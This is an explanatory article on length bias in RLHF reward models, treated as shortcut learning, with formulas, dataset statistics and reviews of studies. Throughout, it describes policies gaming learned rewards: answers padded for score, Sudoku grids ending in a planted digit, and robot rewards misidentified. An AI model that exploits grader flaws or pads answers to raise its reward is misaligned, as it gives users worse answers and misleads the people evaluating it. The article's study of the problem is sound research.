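# Shortcut learning as an explanation of length bias in reward models

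## Reward models and the idea of a shortcut

Length bias is the tendency of a reward model, the network that grades answers during the training of many chat assistants, to score an answer by its length beyond what length contributes to its quality. The bias usually favors longer answers. Researchers first noticed it when language models wrote noticeably more after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the average answer to open-ended questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that nearly all of the gain in score came from the added length.

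*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a model's answers before and after training on human preferences. Asked to use the saying "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence, the model at first wrote one sentence, about a brother who never puts off repairs. After the training it wrote two, about fixing a car's small faults before they grow. Shen and colleagues consider the second answer worse. A reader might consider the two equally good, but even that would need explaining, because training on human preferences should change answers in ways that people prefer, and here it mainly added words.

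One explanation of length bias, borrowed from research on image classification, is that the reward model has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives correct results on data like its training data but for the wrong reason. A rival explanation is that the problem comes from the optimization that follows, which pushes the language model toward answers unlike any that people judged.

### From preference pairs to a policy

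The basic data for RLHF are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$ and two answers, and a person or a model has marked one answer, $y_w$, as preferred to the other, $y_l$. In one of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, the preferred answer is chosen by upvotes on Stack Exchange. In another, a model writes both answers but is instructed, for example, to be unhelpful in one of them, and the label is based on that instruction.

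A reward model $r_\theta$ is a network, usually a language model with a single number as its output, that gives a score to any prompt and answer. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

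The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If both answers get the same score, the probability is one half and the loss on that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if the rejected answer does. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula is the cross-entropy loss of a two-way classifier, so training a reward model means training it to classify pairs. Using any property of the text that helps tell preferred answers from rejected ones will lower its loss, whether or not that property has anything to do with quality.

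Next the reward model stays fixed while a language model, now called the policy $\pi$, trains to obtain high scores from it. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and pays a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

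$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows, in units called nats, as the policy shifts its probability onto answers that the reference policy would rarely write. Shen and colleagues give the penalty two jobs: to hold the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how firmly it holds. For a fixed reward model the policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form,

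$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

so optimization multiplies the reference probability of every answer by a factor that is exponential in its score.

In practice, several algorithms approximate this ideal. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the policy and compares each answer's score with an estimate from a second network, the critic. It then makes answers that beat the estimate more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic and compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate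 reward model. It replaces $r_\theta$ in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts, which it uses to group many of deep learning's odder failures. An image classifier that seems to recognize cows well fails when the cow stands on a beach, because most cows in its training pictures stood on grass and it could rely on the grass. A network may also label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned little about the disease and had instead learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan.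 Since some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, knowing the hospital gave a fair guess at the diagnosis.

Their clearest example is a toy task in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are each enough to sort these pictures without error: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. People go by shape, but the network, which had three fully connected layers, learned to go by location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes could appear elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures singles out shape as the right feature, so it is hard to say that the network failed to learn its task. Which feature a network learns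 depends on its design as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design largely ignores position.

They then sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, and most of these are useless, like calling a picture a star whenever it contains a white pixel. A smaller set contains the training solutions, which are the rules that classify the training data correctly. Some of these fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. The rules that pass this in-distribution test form a still smaller set. It includes the intended solution, which also works on out-of-distribution data, meaning examples from a different distribution. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution one.

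This definition is narrower than everyday usage, where any easy trick counts. A model that memorizes noise and does poorly on held-out data has not taken a shortcut in this sense. A shortcut works well on held-out data, so it can go unnoticed for years. More data of the same kind will not expose it, because the spurious feature (the grass, the metal token) goes with the label there too. To detect it, someone has to deliberately break the link between feature and label and measure what happens to accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues concede a weakness in the definition, which is that the intended rule depends on who is judging. The rule is uncontroversial for stars and moons, but people disagree about what makes a good answer.

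### From pictures to answers

In a reward model, the answer corresponds to the picture, the annotator's preference to the label, and length to the grass. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs corresponds to accuracy on held-out pictures. Suppose that annotators chose the longer answer in most pairs because it happened to cover more of what the question asked for. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to check coverage or to measure length. Either rule would do well on further pairs from the same annotators and language models. The rules would disagree only on pairs where the longer answer is worse.

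Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, put this formally. They divide the features of an answer into those that carry what people want, $z_g$, and spurious ones, $z_s$, such as length, an agreeable tone or flattery. The true reward depends on $z_g$ alone. A reward model has learned a shortcut when

$$P_{\text{o.o.d.}}\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) > r_\theta(x,y_l)\big] \;\ll\; P_{\text{i.d.}}\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) > r_\theta(x,y_l)\big],$$

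that is, when it ranks far fewer pairs correctly out of distribution than in distribution. In the out-of-distribution data $z_g$ is distributed as before, but $z_s$ no longer goes with the preferred answer. "Out of distribution" therefore asks for nothing exotic. Perfectly ordinary answers will do, provided that the short ones win as often as the long ones.

The idea of a shortcut fits reward models imperfectly. Grass is never part of a cow, but a longer answer is sometimes better because it is longer, and a clean division into $z_g$ and $z_s$ assumes there is no such overlap. Reward models are also less accurate on their in-distribution test than image classifiers are. The standard ones that Singhal and colleagues trained agreed with between 61.5 and 80 percent of held-out preferences. "Passing" can therefore only mean that the rule helps predict preferences on new pairs of the same kind,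 even if it gets many of them wrong.

The larger difference is that, after training, a reward model's mistakes change the answers it is given to score. An image classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows has no effect on which photographs people take, so it errs only as often as someone happens to photograph a cow on a beach. Policy training, however, raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every thousand answers from the reference policy and adds 1 point to the score, while all other answers score alike. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flaw by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and 96 percent of its answers contain it. On a held-out test, the same flaw would have lowered the reward model's accuracy by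 at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, built a case of this kind in which every quantity can be checked. A model had to complete Sudoku grids, and its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. They trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labeled valid. Among those labeled valid, they planted 500 invalid grids that ended in the digit 7, and they let no other grid end in 7. The classifier labeled 99.3 percent of held-out grids correctly. A policy trained to maximize its reward soon ended about 85 percent of its grids in 7. The policy's average reward rose above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fewer than 15 percent of its grids were valid. A model trained to imitate the grids labeled valid, including the planted ones, had produced valid grids 74.7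 percent of the time.

The planted 7 was a labeling error. In a second version, all the labels were correct, which makes it closer to length bias. In the training data, 99.9 percent of the invalid grids repeated a digit among their last nine, so the absence of a repeat predicted validity almost perfectly. The classifier labeled 99.9 percent of held-out grids correctly. During the first 1,500 steps of training, the policy mostly wrote grids without such a repeat and received an average reward of at least 0.98, but 92.8 percent of these grids were invalid. Pang and colleagues used a toy task with tiny networks because such correlations are hard to control in real text. Their experiments show that a nearly perfect score on held-out data does not protect a reward model from being exploited once a policy optimizes against it. They do not measure how often natural preference data contains correlations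 that can be exploited this way.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the pattern in simulated robots. For a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon, they trained a reward on 52,326 preference pairs, and it agreed with 97.6 percent of held-out preferences. Most of the training runs had brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth predicted preference about as well as the distance did. The learned reward came to depend on the signed difference, and by that measure a spoon behind the patient's head is better than a spoon in the mouth. The robot optimized on the learned reward succeeded in 60 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. On a task of scratching an itch, the success rates were 1 and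 97 percent. The learned reward also gave the failing behavior a higher score than the successful one, which rules out weak optimization as the cause.

In the feeding task, the shortcut and the departure from the training data occur together, since hardly any of the runs people compared had the spoon behind the head. A reward model can use length as a shortcut without departing from the training data, because preference data contain many long answers, so it is open to dispute whether length bias is a failure inside or outside the training distribution.

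### How the idea crossed over

Researchers had documented length as a shortcut in language data well before anyone said that reward models relied on it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied datasets in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair to fit a requested relation. The task requires both sentences, but a simple text classifier that saw only the second was right 67 percent of the time on the best-known dataset, where always guessing the most common label gives 34 percent. The clues included words such as "nobody" or "never", which suggested a contradiction, and sentence length. Sentences that followed from the first tended to be short, perhaps because workers made them by deleting words,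 and sentences that neither followed nor contradicted tended to be long. Models built for the task lost about 14 points of accuracy on the examples that the one-sentence classifier got wrong, and the paper already described models as exploiting "shortcuts".

Geirhos and colleagues cited this work, listed word length among the shortcut features of language tasks, and classed reward hacking as shortcut learning. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Their example is a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it could never lose. People had written that reward by hand, so only the program playing the game was learning. In RLHF, the reward model learns too, and the policy then exploits the shortcut that the reward model has learned. Pang and colleagues were among the first to describe this sequence for text. They listed output length among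 the patterns a policy might exploit, and gave the hypothetical example of annotators who carelessly mark every long paragraph in a negotiation as effective.

According to Singhal and colleagues, most earlier researchers attributed the growth in answer length under RLHF to a quirk of PPO. Two 2023 papers attributed it to the reward model instead. Shen and colleagues wrote of a reward model that "finds shortcuts", and their argument was close to the classical one. A reward model that relies on length may look almost perfect on a held-out test because the link between length and preference holds there, but it fails when PPO shifts the distribution of answers. They took their causal diagram from the robotics work of Tien and colleagues and their remedy from the literature on biased language datasets, where *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) had tested ways of training a model in an ensemble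 that absorbs a known bias. Singhal and colleagues also cited the inference datasets as a precedent. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time and traced the lengthening mainly to the reward model.

Later work applied the idea to reward hacking more generally. In a blog post, Deng and Yang (2024) used the name "data-induced reward hacking" for cases where a spurious correlation in the training data makes the exploit possible. Ye and colleagues went further and recast reward hacking in preference-based training as shortcut learning, treating verbosity, tone and flattery as instances of the same fault. This account is probably too broad. Pang and colleagues had distinguished spurious correlations from a second problem, in which the training data never covered some kind of output and its reward is therefore arbitrary. An arbitrary score for gibberish is not a shortcut in Geirhos's taxonomy,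 because the reward model did not learn it from any feature of the training data.

By 2026 the term "shortcut learning" was established in work on reward models, though its use was somewhat loose. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) has a section on "Verbosity and Stylistic Shortcut Learning". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization as two names for the same behavior, although Tien and colleagues had distinguished them. In goal misgeneralization, the policy learns the wrong goal even though the true reward is present throughout training, whereas in their robot experiments the reward itself was wrong.

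*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as a shortcut only if the reward model relies on it, a condition that looser usage tends to drop. A preferred answer that is longer than its rival does no harm if the model would still prefer it without the padding, and a pair that looks harmless can do harm if the model's preference rests on surface features. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the particular model and the point it has reached in training. The dataset itself can contain what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut opportunity, a feature that would work well enough if a model came to rely on it.

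## Why longer answers are preferred in the data, and whether length is spurious

A reward model can learn to use length only if length predicts preference in its training data. Singhal and colleagues measured how well it does so in three datasets, which differ in subject and in where the labels come from:

| Dataset | Prompts | Source of the labels | Size | Mean answer length | Longer answer preferred |
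|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Questions that call for a long answer | Human annotators | 19,600 examples | 169 tokens | 55.7% |
| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 100,000 pairs | 236 tokens | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | The instruction behind each answer | 40,000 pairs | 45 tokens | 63.1% |

They trained a reward model and then a policy on each dataset, starting from Llama-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. To check whether a policy had improved, they used AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators that run on OpenAI's models. They warned that this panel may itself favor long answers.

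The imbalance toward longer answers is small. A reward model that used only which answer was longer could lower its loss from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.687 on WebGPT and 0.658 on RLCD. But the trained reward models did not predict these preferences very well either, with held-out accuracies of 61.5 percent on WebGPT, 70 percent on Stack and 80 percent on RLCD. Always choosing the longer answer beats chance by almost half as much as they do.

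Other preference data show the same pattern. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared answer lengths in 14 widely used datasets and found that the preferred answers were generally longer. They took this as a sign that human annotators prefer longer answers. But in at least one of the datasets the labels came from a reward model, and in another the preferred answers were written by GPT-4, so human preference cannot be the whole reason.

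### Where the correlation comes from

The largest imbalance in the table, 63.1 percent, is in RLCD. Its labels follow from the instructions given to the model, and nobody compared the answers, so annotators' preference for long answers cannot have caused the imbalance. Presumably it arises because a model writes less when told to be unhelpful.

Where people do choose, the obvious reason to prefer a longer answer is that it contains more. Hu and colleagues tried to separate this from a taste for length as such. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

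$$Q(z\mid x) \;\propto\; D(z\mid x) + H(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is "desirability", meaning the qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. $H$ is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate from the conditional entropy of the text. They tested on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, so its ordinary answers have a win rate of 50 percent.

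The first experiments varied desirability while holding entropy roughly constant. Prompting GPT-4 to be biased, illogical or offensive brought its win rate far below 50 percent. Pasting each answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, also brought the win rate below 50 percent. Later experiments varied the amount of information. The win rate was 16.0 percent when the prompt asked for brief answers and 65.8 percent when it asked for detailed ones.

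So GPT-4, at least, does not reward length regardless of content. The experiment is weaker evidence about subtler padding. Word-for-word repetition is easy to notice, but a closing paragraph that restates the answer in new words is harder to catch, and an entropy estimate may well count the new words as information. The two parts of the formula are also less separate than they look, because the paper defines desirability as the probability that the judge accepts the answer, which is close to the preference that desirability is supposed to explain.

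Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers of set lengths. Answers averaging 146 words won 20.7 percent of comparisons, and the win rate rose to 62.6 percent at 541 words and 71.2 percent at 708 words. At 913 words it fell to 67.0 percent, although the entropy was still rising. They attribute the drop to very long answers being less desirable, for example because they are less consistent.

A more informative answer is not always better, either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. In 32 percent of the original pairs, the more informative answer was the worse one. When the researchers raised that share to half, the judges' accuracy dropped from more than 65 percent to slightly above chance. These judges were using informativeness as a shortcut in the strict sense. So even if length matters only because it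 brings information, a judge can still go wrong by relying on it.

Annotators may also take length as a sign of effort or care without weighing what the extra sentences contain. This is hard to isolate, because a rater who rewards effort and a rater who rewards content will choose the same answer in most pairs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing attorneys to compare model-written legal work at three deliberately different levels of quality. The attorneys chose the intended better one in only 66.9 percent of comparisons, which leaves room for such cues even in expert judgments. Agreement among raters would not settle the matter either, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, raters can agree when they all respond to the same surface feature. Hu and colleagues describe one case that points the other way, in which GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500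 words on whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one.

### Human judges and model judges

That anecdote fits a common belief that language models prefer long answers and people tolerate them. The belief matters because models now label much preference data and do much of the grading afterwards, but the measurements support a weaker version of it.

Hu and colleagues gave the same comparisons to 25 people who work with language models, with five raters for each portion of the data. The brief answers had a win rate of 10.8 percent with the human raters and 16.0 percent with GPT-4. The detailed answers had win rates of 61.6 percent and 65.8 percent, so the gap between brief and detailed was about 50 points for both. When the answers came from Llama-3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, two open models, people again rejected the brief ones more often than GPT-4 did. The raters were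 a small group of specialists, and they compared the brief answers with references that averaged 364 words. Still, anyone who calls GPT-4's preference in these comparisons a bias has to explain why the human raters shared it.

In several newer benchmarks, models and people differ, usually modestly, in how strongly they prefer longer responses. On spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a preference for longer responses of 17.3 percent among model judges and 12.9 percent among human judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages and found that the gap varied by judge. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than humans did and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored them about 2 points less. On average, the judges favored longer responses 4.7 points more than humans did. Human preferences also varied. Hindi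 annotators judging relevance preferred the longer response 85.6 percent of the time, though this may reflect the particular Hindi responses as much as the annotators.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared the grades that people and models gave to answers about code. The gap between the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.179 with answer length, so length explained about 3 percent of the variation in the gap. The models were stricter than people at every length, and the gap was largest for short answers. They scored answers under 100 words 4.85 points lower than people did, and answers between 100 and 300 words 1.16 points lower.

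Pairs that people rate as ties give a more direct test, because a model judge that ignored length would choose the longer response half the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose it in 68.7 percent of the cases where they did not also call a tie, with a range from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. *AudioJudge* (2025) ran a similar test on spoken answers whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens, and every model it tested preferred the longer one. This is good evidence of a bias that people do not share. However, a tie can mean that a rater noticed a small advantage and did not think it worth reporting, and the longer answer may have had that advantage more often.

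A large effect of length on a judge's rankings is hard to interpret without a human baseline. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions, and up to 3 places higher on longer simulated consultations. A doctor might also have ranked the longer answers higher, because a longer answer can mention a contraindication that a shorter one omits.

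Even if models and people had the same length bias, it would do more harm in an automated judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length because human annotators showed similar biases in the data the designers examined. After the benchmark had a public leaderboard, it became clear that the models being ranked could exploit the preference for length. One model scored 22.9 percent when asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible.

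Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's choice between model $m$ and baseline $b$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{sd}}\Big) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the general strength of the two models, $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the middle term for the difference in length. This difference is divided by its standard deviation and flattened so that very large differences count little more than large ones. After fitting the formula, they set the middle term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. The same model's scores now ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where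 users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement is borderline ($p = 0.07$).

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an "undesirable mediator", a path of influence from the model to the judge that should be closed. The regression cannot test this assumption. If a model's longer answers also contain more, the length coefficient absorbs some of the effect of that content, and setting it to zero removes that effect too. Hu and colleagues' results illustrate the possible problem, since brief answers that won 10.8 percent of the time with human raters had a length-controlled win rate of 35.2 percent. The two numbers measure different things, because the raters compared the actual answers and the regression estimates the result for answers of equal length. But raters who reject a short answer because it left something out are not making an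 error that needs correcting.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds that the expected length of an answer is undefined for many questions. In its example, one model's length-controlled score still varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on the length the model was told to aim for. The paper proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, which removes the ambiguity for the judge.

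### When people want the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the effect of length on preference depends on the question. In their examples, someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct one. They call the first kind of query length-sensitive and the second length-neutral. Treating length as a nuisance for every query would remove a real part of what people prefer, and they think this is why reward models lose accuracy under earlier length corrections.

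The examples are plausible, but the experiment classified pairs by which answer annotators preferred, not by the prompt. Bu and colleagues labeled a pair length-sensitive if annotators had preferred the longer answer and length-neutral if they had preferred the shorter one. The garlic question would count as length-sensitive if annotators had preferred its longer answer, and any pair in which an annotator carelessly chose the shorter answer counts as length-neutral. The split can help test whether a reward model favors longer answers when it should not, but it cannot show that only some kinds of question call for length.

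Their better evidence comes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which draws on Reddit. They computed the correlation between human ratings and answer length separately for forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and found that it differed between forums. This counts against using a single length correction for all questions, because if ratings rise with length at different rates for legal and baking answers, one penalty per token will be wrong for at least one of them. It does not prove that length caused the ratings in any forum. Singhal and colleagues, whose work did the most to make length suspect, had also acknowledged that length may be a legitimate feature to optimize, since it can reflect greater informativeness.

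### Two meanings of "spurious"

Whether length is spurious depends partly on what the word means. On a causal definition, length is spurious if changing it alone leaves true quality unchanged. A statistical definition asks instead whether length helps to predict true quality once the other features of the answer are known. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the statistical one. For a prompt $x$, a list of measurable features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ and a true reward $R$, feature $\phi_i$ is spurious when

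$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R \mid x,\, \phi_i,\, (\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R \mid x,\, (\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big].$$

The subscript $\mu$ stands for the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers on which someone tests the reward model.

The two definitions can disagree about an ordinary answer. Suppose a correct but thin answer has four sentences, all useful, and its writer adds four more. Two of the new sentences supply missing facts, and the other two are padding that restates what is already there. Let true quality be the number of useful sentences, so that padding does no harm. The answer grows from four sentences to eight, and its quality rises from 4 to 6. Deleting the two padded sentences would leave the quality at 6. Length is therefore spurious under the causal definition, because padding alone does not change quality.

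Suppose that the longer answers in a dataset all grew in this way, with added text that is useful about half the time, and that the list of features includes length, tone and formatting but no count of useful facts. Each additional sentence then predicts half a point of quality, so length is not statistically spurious. It becomes spurious if someone adds the count of useful facts to the list, because length predicts nothing more about quality once that count is known. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which features the researcher measures, and useful facts are much harder to count than tokens.

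The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a padded sentence hurts the reader as much as a useful sentence helps, the added paragraph gains two points and loses two. Length then doesn't predict quality in this dataset, so it is statistically spurious even though padding makes answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues list the conditions under which the definitions agree, and each version of the example breaks one of them. The first has an unmeasured cause, useful content, that makes answers both longer and better, and the second has two effects that cancel exactly.

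Lamparth and colleagues treat the causal definition of "spurious" as the basic one and the statistical definition as the part of it that data can reveal, only under assumptions. They concede that natural length usually isn't spurious by their own test, because it contributes directly through comprehensiveness. The causal definition is also hard to apply because nobody can change length alone. Lengthening an answer means adding text, and the result depends on what that text is. Hu and colleagues added copies of the same answer, and the win rate fell. Other text might have left it unchanged or raised it.

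The statistical conclusion also holds only for one distribution of answers and one group of judges. Lamparth and colleagues treat human and model annotators as separate audit distributions for this reason, and the tie-breaking results suggest that they are right to. Similarly, the rate of half a point per sentence applies only when people or models add useful and useless text in equal amounts. A policy rewarded for each extra sentence may not keep that mixture. If it added ten sentences of pure padding, the answer's predicted quality would rise by five points with no real improvement, so even a reward model that had estimated the value of length correctly on its training data would overrate the answer.

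## How a reward model comes to rely on length

Length predicts preference only weakly in the training data, but it correlates strongly with the scores of reward models trained on that data. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score within each set, and averaged the results. Because each set answers a single prompt, the correlation can't be explained by some questions needing longer answers than others. The last two columns of the table show the results after they balanced the training data by length.

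| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Held-out accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

If lengths and scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.72 means that the WebGPT reward model scores the longer of two answers higher about 76 percent of the time. WebGPT's annotators preferred the longer answer 55.7 percent of the time. The reward models for Stack and RLCD score the longer answer higher 69 and 73 percent of the time, respectively. WebGPT has the weakest imbalance toward long answers in its data but the strongest correlation between length and score, so the size of the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

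A high correlation between reward and length doesn't prove that the network measures length, because a reward model that checked coverage would also tend to favor longer answers.

### When quality is hard to read

A weak correlation can become a strong one even if nothing goes wrong in training. The following example is an illustration, and it uses least squares in place of the Bradley–Terry loss to keep the algebra short. For each preference pair, let $q$ be the difference in quality between the two answers and $\ell$ the difference in length. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The reward model can measure length exactly but gets only a noisy reading of quality, $m = q + e$, where the error $e$ has variance $s$ and is independent of everything else. Its score difference is $a\,m + b\,\ell$, and training picks the weights that bring this as close as possible to $q$. Minimizing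 the mean squared error gives two equations,

$$a(1+s) + 0.3\,b = 1, \qquad 0.3\,a + b = 0.3,$$

with the solution

$$a = \frac{1-0.09}{1+s-0.09}, \qquad b = \frac{0.3\,s}{1+s-0.09}.$$

The table shows the results for three levels of noise. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, assuming normal distributions. In the last column, the weights are the same but length is no longer related to quality.

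| Noise variance $s$ | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when length is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 76% | 74% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 64% | 57% |

With a perfect reading of quality, the reward model gives length no weight. At $s=9$, one standard deviation of extra length raises an answer's reward three times as much as one standard deviation of extra quality. These weights are the best ones for this data. A reward model that used only its reading of quality would be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for one that also used length, so the model that uses length would score higher on a held-out test. When length stops being informative, that model's accuracy falls to 57 percent, while the accuracy of the model that ignores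 length stays at 60 percent. The length rule is therefore a shortcut, although a mild one compared with that of an image classifier that fails to recognize cows on beaches.

The correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.72 because the score captures everything that length can predict about quality but only a small part of the remaining variation in quality. For any best linear predictor that includes length,

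$$\operatorname{corr}(\text{score},\ell) = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(q,\ell)}{\operatorname{corr}(q,\text{score})}.$$

As the reward model measures quality less accurately, the denominator falls toward 0.3 and the ratio rises toward 1. In the extreme case, the model can use only length, so its scores correlate perfectly with a feature that barely predicts the label.

The formula also gives a rough benchmark for the real reward models. In WebGPT, the longer response is preferred in 55.7 percent of pairs, and the reward model's accuracy is 61.5 percent. Assuming normality again, these figures correspond to correlations of 0.18 between length and preference and 0.35 between score and preference. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives 0.50, the correlation between length and score that the best possible use of length would produce. Stack and RLCD give almost the same value. The measured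 correlation is close to this benchmark on Stack (0.55) but well above it on WebGPT (0.72) and RLCD (0.67).

This calculation is rough, and the excess may have a cause other than a defect in the learning process. Eight answers from one language model probably differ less in quality than the two answers in a preference pair, especially in RLCD, where one answer comes from a model told to be unhelpful. If quality varies less, length accounts for more of the variation in score. Still, a label that is hard to predict from the text seems enough to produce much of the amplification, even without such a defect.

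### Uncertain pairs and confident errors

Singhal and colleagues also looked for signs of this difficulty during training. They trained reward models for five epochs, or passes through the data, and from the second epoch on they recorded each pair's confidence, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. For most pairs, average confidence was close to zero and changed little from epoch to epoch. The reward models hardly learned to tell these answers apart, even though they saw the correct label several times.

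They then grouped the pairs by average confidence and computed how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one. This share rose almost linearly with confidence. When a reward model was confidently right, the preferred answer was usually longer, and in the overwhelming majority of its confident errors the preferred answer was shorter. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT. The errors were therefore not random, but the pattern doesn't isolate length as the cause, because a reward model that overvalued the amount of content would make similar errors.

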